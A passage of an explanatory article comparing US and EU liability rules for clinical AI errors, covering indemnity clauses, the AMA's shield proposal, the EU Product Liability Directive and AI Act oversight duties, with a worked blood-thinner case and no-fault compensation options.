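Without a ban on these clauses, the AMA's other demands could achieve little. A new law might make the company liable to the patient, but the company could then use the clauses to recover the money from the practice.

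An indemnity can also require the company to cover the hospital. Mello advises hospitals to bargain for this, for the developer to carry adequate insurance, and for the removal of disclaimers from the terms of use, because buyers currently have the stronger position. A large hospital system may win these concessions, but a two-doctor practice that accepts standard terms online probably won't.

The opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026) argues that these terms are also bad business, because careful clinicians are the customers a company most wants and they will eventually read what they agreed to. It suggests that investors ask founders how they divide liability between the platform and the prescribing clinician. The argument may persuade companies that sell to individual clinicians, but a nurse whose hospital bought the software never saw the contract.

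Compulsory insurance addresses the risk that a company can't pay damages. If a start-up loses a $1 million case and has no money to pay, the patient's lawyer will look for a hospital or doctor to sue. An insurer would also want evidence of how well the product works before setting a premium, so a company with poor performance data might pay more.

### American rules the proposal would not remove

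State medical boards license doctors and can discipline them whether or not a patient sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents these boards, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. The Federation expects a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation to be able to explain why, and warns that following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it if the outcome is poor.

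This is sensible advice about record-keeping, but it leaves the doctor to explain the decision in both cases. The guidance does not bind state boards, which decide individual cases under their own laws. Protection from malpractice claims would not stop a board from disciplining a doctor unless the legislature extended that protection to board discipline.

Federal anti-discrimination law adds another duty. Under 45 CFR 92.210, a 2024 regulation, healthcare providers that receive federal funds must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through decision support tools. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI. One such formula, used by laboratories for years, raised estimates of kidney function for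 Black patients, which could delay their referral for a transplant.

In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA calls the final rule much more permissive than the original proposal but objects that it creates new liability for physicians who rely on algorithms. The objection is reasonable for a doctor who can't see what a model uses. Federal officials partly allowed for this. They said that in judging whether a provider's efforts were reasonable, they may consider its size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer disclosed. Federal rules also require developers of electronic health records to make certain information about AI available to users, as the AMA notes. The AMA's proposed duty of disclosure would help physicians comply if it covered every AI company, but a state law could not release them from the federal duty.

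Decision support software can be exempt from device regulation only if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA's January 2026 guidance advises developers to state the intended users and patients, describe the method and its supporting data in plain language, report how well the software performed in testing, and show which facts about the patient it used and which were missing. A program that recommends a lower drug dose could meet this condition if it displayed the kidney result and the dosing guideline, but not if it displayed only "lower dose, 92%".

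The FDA considers whether software enables clinicians to review its advice independently, but doesn't check whether a doctor with 30 patients actually does so. A company whose software is spared from regulation because it allows this review can later tell a court that the doctor should have noticed the error. For software outside the FDA's authority, the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) finds no national policy or governance structure.

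### Europe's new product liability directive

The new European Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so the patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The patient does have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on a machine in the hospital or on the company's servers. The directive exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Tools already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but a tool substantially changed by an update or continued learning counts as a new product. The maker also remains responsible for defects from updates or learning under its control. This addresses a gap that Lawton and colleagues identified in British law, which assesses a product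 as of the date of supply.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong answer does not by itself prove a defect. If a company tells hospitals that half of its tool's flags are false and the tool performs as described, one more false flag may not be a defect. A patient might have a stronger case by showing that the tool makes far more errors in patients with kidney disease than its maker disclosed. A 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on pacemakers may help such a patient, because it allowed courts to treat every device in a series with an abnormal risk of failure as defective, without proof that the particular device was faulty.

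Patients will also find it easier to get evidence. Once a patient has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For AI this could include test results, logs and complaints from other hospitals. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company does not disclose the evidence it was ordered to produce;
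- the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely for the court to presume it. The directive's preamble gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. American plaintiffs in software cases have often struggled with this kind of proof. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

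The company's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because a doctor or hospital also made a mistake, and no contract can exclude it. After paying, the company may try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law or their contract, so indemnity clauses could matter in Europe too, though they would not affect the patient. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool outside the maker's control, for instance by retraining it, can become liable as a manufacturer.

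The directive does not require companies to carry insurance, but European medical device law already requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to their size and the device's risk.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build AI and how organisations use it. Much clinical AI counts as high-risk, including AI that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell staff and their representatives before introducing the system.

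The word "authority" would matter to a nurse who needs a doctor's permission to go against an alert, because a hospital could hardly name her as the software's overseer if she can't overrule it. Naming an overseer may also make it easier to find someone to blame, so requiring training and support is as important as requiring a human overseer.

These duties do not yet apply. For AI in medical devices, amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems listed separately in the Act, which include emergency triage software, the new date is 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed exempting medical devices from the direct application of most of the high-risk rules. The Act is enforced mainly through regulators and fines and gives injured patients no right to compensation. A breach could still help a patient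 prove negligence, or a defect under the product liability directive.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among member states and the European Parliament.

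Clinicians lost less than this might suggest, because the preamble to the proposal excluded cases in which an AI only gave advice and a human then decided what to do, on the grounds that the harm could be traced to the human's decision. Most clinical decision support works this way. The drafters evidently thought ordinary negligence law could handle such cases. It can identify someone to sue, but it leaves the clinician in the same position as before.

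A European doctor can still be liable for negligence under national law, which varies by country, whatever happens to any claim against the AI's maker. In Germany, a court generally presumes that a doctor's gross error caused the patient's injury if the error was capable of causing it. A doctor who ignored an obvious contradiction between the AI's advice and the patient's test results could face that presumption.

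### One wrong flag under three sets of rules

Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use software that flags patients who need a blood thinner. The software recommends a full dose for a 74-year-old woman based on an eight-month-old kidney test, but doesn't show its date. A test from last week shows that her kidneys are failing, which makes a full dose dangerous. The hospital never connected the software to its new laboratory system. The doctor could find the recent result by opening another page, but she accepts the recommendation, and the patient has a disabling bleed.

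| | Current US law | The AMA's proposal | European rules, for a tool marketed in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor** | Liable if a careful doctor would have checked the recent test | Protected if she used the tool as intended | Liable under national negligence law |
| **Hospital** | Liable for an employed doctor's negligence, and perhaps for the missing connection | Responsible because it required the tool | Liable under national law, much as in the US |
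| **Company** | Liable if the patient proves a defect under state law | Responsible for the product's error, and insured | Strictly liable if the product was defective |
| **Indemnity clause** | May pass the company's loss to the hospital | The AMA objects to such clauses | Can't reduce what the patient receives |

Under current American law, the doctor is in a weak position. Checking kidney function before prescribing such a drug is ordinary practice, and the hospital required her to use the software but not to accept its advice. The company is also more exposed to liability than in most AI cases, because the patient can point to a specific flaw, the missing date on the screen, and a safer design that would have shown it. The flaw resembles the misleading layout in *Lowe v. Cerner*. The company would reply that the doctor was responsible for checking, much as HeartWise did.

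Under the AMA's proposal, a doctor's liability could depend on one sentence in the software's manual. She may lose her protection from liability if the manual includes the instruction "confirm current kidney function before prescribing", but she has a good argument that she used the software as intended if the manual states that it takes kidney function into account.

A law that simply removed the doctor's liability could reduce the patient's compensation. Suppose a jury assesses the damages at $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the company and 20% to the hospital. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient could lose $500,000. The AMA says that responsibility should fall on the company, and possibly on the hospital that required the tool, so the law would need to transfer the doctor's share to them. It would also need to specify whether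 the patient still had to prove a defect.

If the missing date made the product defective, the European patient could claim the full amount from the company, even though the hospital had failed to connect the laboratory system. The company might later argue with the hospital over who should bear the cost, but the patient would not have to wait. The European rules help this patient more than the doctor, who could still be sued.

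Both reforms would leave the doctor as the main defendant if the software was right and the doctor overruled it. Suppose the software recommended a lower dose, the doctor prescribed a full one, and the patient bled. A European patient would have no defective product to base a claim on, and the AMA's proposal would not clearly protect an American doctor.

### What hospitals, device makers and patients stand to gain

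Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems' performance, because flaws in opaque software are hard to identify. This is fair for errors inside the model, but less convincing for errors that come from the hospital's own choices, such as the alert threshold, staffing or a missing connection to the laboratory, which the developer often can't see. The AMA's rule on mandatory tools would give hospitals a reason to check those choices before telling staff to use the software.

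The rule could also be easy to evade. A hospital might call a tool optional while ranking doctors by how often they accept its advice. UC Davis described its sepsis protocol as recommended, but the nurse who followed it thought it was mandatory. A workable law would have to define a mandate by what happens to staff who decline to use the tool, as well as by the policy's wording.

AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, has focused more on regulation. It wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI in devices and to avoid post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Lighter monitoring makes sense for a low-risk product, but monitoring data would also show whether a tool's errors were normal or the result of a defect. Without that data, both patients and companies would have more trouble proving their case. Companies may also argue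 that wider liability will raise prices or keep useful tools off the market. That could happen, but current law already leaves much of the cost of injuries with patients, doctors and hospitals.

The AMA has a clear interest in the liability shield, which would protect the physicians it represents. The AMA has said that concerns over liability make physicians hesitant to adopt AI, so a shield could bring AI companies more customers even as it increased their liability. Patients benefit if a solvent company pays promptly, but they lose if the law removes the defendant who is easiest to sue and leaves them to litigate over a neural network.

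Hilbert, the University of California professor quoted by Bettelheim, says "you can't just hold the end user responsible". The blood-thinner case supports him, since three parties could each have prevented the injury, but it also gives a reason not to exempt the end user entirely.

### Whether a shield would make doctors careless

A common objection to shields is that people take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. In the invented case, suppose checking the date of a kidney test takes $3 worth of the doctor's time, and one recommendation in 200 relies on a dangerously outdated result. If each missed error costs her an average of $20,000 in liability, the check saves her $100 on average. An unconditional shield would reduce that saving to zero. Her conscience and professional pride would still give her reasons to check, but a busy doctor has many other patients who need that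 time.

A liability shield that the clinician loses if she skips a reasonable check would preserve her incentive to check. It would still protect her when a check could not have found the error, for instance if the recent kidney result was missing from every record she could open.

There is little evidence that liability makes doctors more careful. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they bore full responsibility did not make their diagnoses more accurate. A 2020 review in *JAMA* by Mello and three colleagues found that most American studies did not detect better care where doctors faced a higher risk of malpractice liability. These studies compared degrees of liability, so they don't show what would happen if liability disappeared.

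The objection also leaves out the company's incentives. A more careful doctor protects her own patients, but a company that adds the test date to its screen protects patients at every hospital that uses the system. Liability may therefore do more good when it falls on the company, as long as the company learns about the injuries and can't pass on the cost.

### Enterprise liability and no-fault compensation

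Under enterprise liability, the patient sues the hospital or health system, and the individual doctor is not a defendant. This goes further than vicarious liability, which leaves the doctor open to a claim. A similar arrangement already covers doctors at US veterans' hospitals, where patients bring negligence claims against the United States. President Clinton's administration considered enterprise liability nationwide in 1993, but dropped it after opposition from doctors' groups, which feared that doctors would lose their independence.

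Enterprise liability suits clinical AI because it applies whether the doctor followed wrong advice or overruled right advice, so the doctor has less to fear from either choice. The hospital also chooses the software and can spot patterns across thousands of patients. But the patient still has to prove negligence, and a hospital that pays for its doctors' mistakes may control them more tightly, for instance by disciplining every override that ends badly. The legal change would work best if doctors were also protected from such discipline. It would do little for doctors who own their practice, like the two in *Sampson*, because their own business would have to pay.

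No-fault compensation removes the need to prove negligence. In New Zealand, a public scheme pays for injuries caused by treatment, and patients generally can't sue for compensatory damages. Sweden's patient insurance covers certain avoidable injuries and harm from faulty or incorrectly used medical equipment. Under such a scheme, the woman with the bleed might receive compensation without anyone deciding whether the doctor, the hospital or the company was most to blame. Regulators can still investigate a dangerous doctor separately.

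These schemes still have to determine causation. If an AI misses a tumour, someone has to decide whether earlier treatment would have helped. The schemes also tend to pay less than a successful American lawsuit, though they can compensate many patients who would never have sued.

A levy on each use of AI could fund a no-fault scheme limited to AI injuries. The United States funds compensation for vaccine injuries in a similar way, with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. If hospitals used AI for 10 million recommendations a year, and 100 resulting injuries qualified for an average of $400,000 each, compensation would total $40 million, or $4 per recommendation, plus the cost of running the scheme. However, a scheme limited to AI would create disputes about whether an injury involved AI, because a patient harmed by a wrong dose would have to sue in the ordinary way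 if no software was involved.

A flat levy would also charge a careful company as much as a careless one. The scheme could instead raise the rate for tools that cause more injuries, as insurers do for drivers with a poor record. It would then need reliable data on how each tool performs after sale, including how often clinicians overrule it and what happens to those patients.
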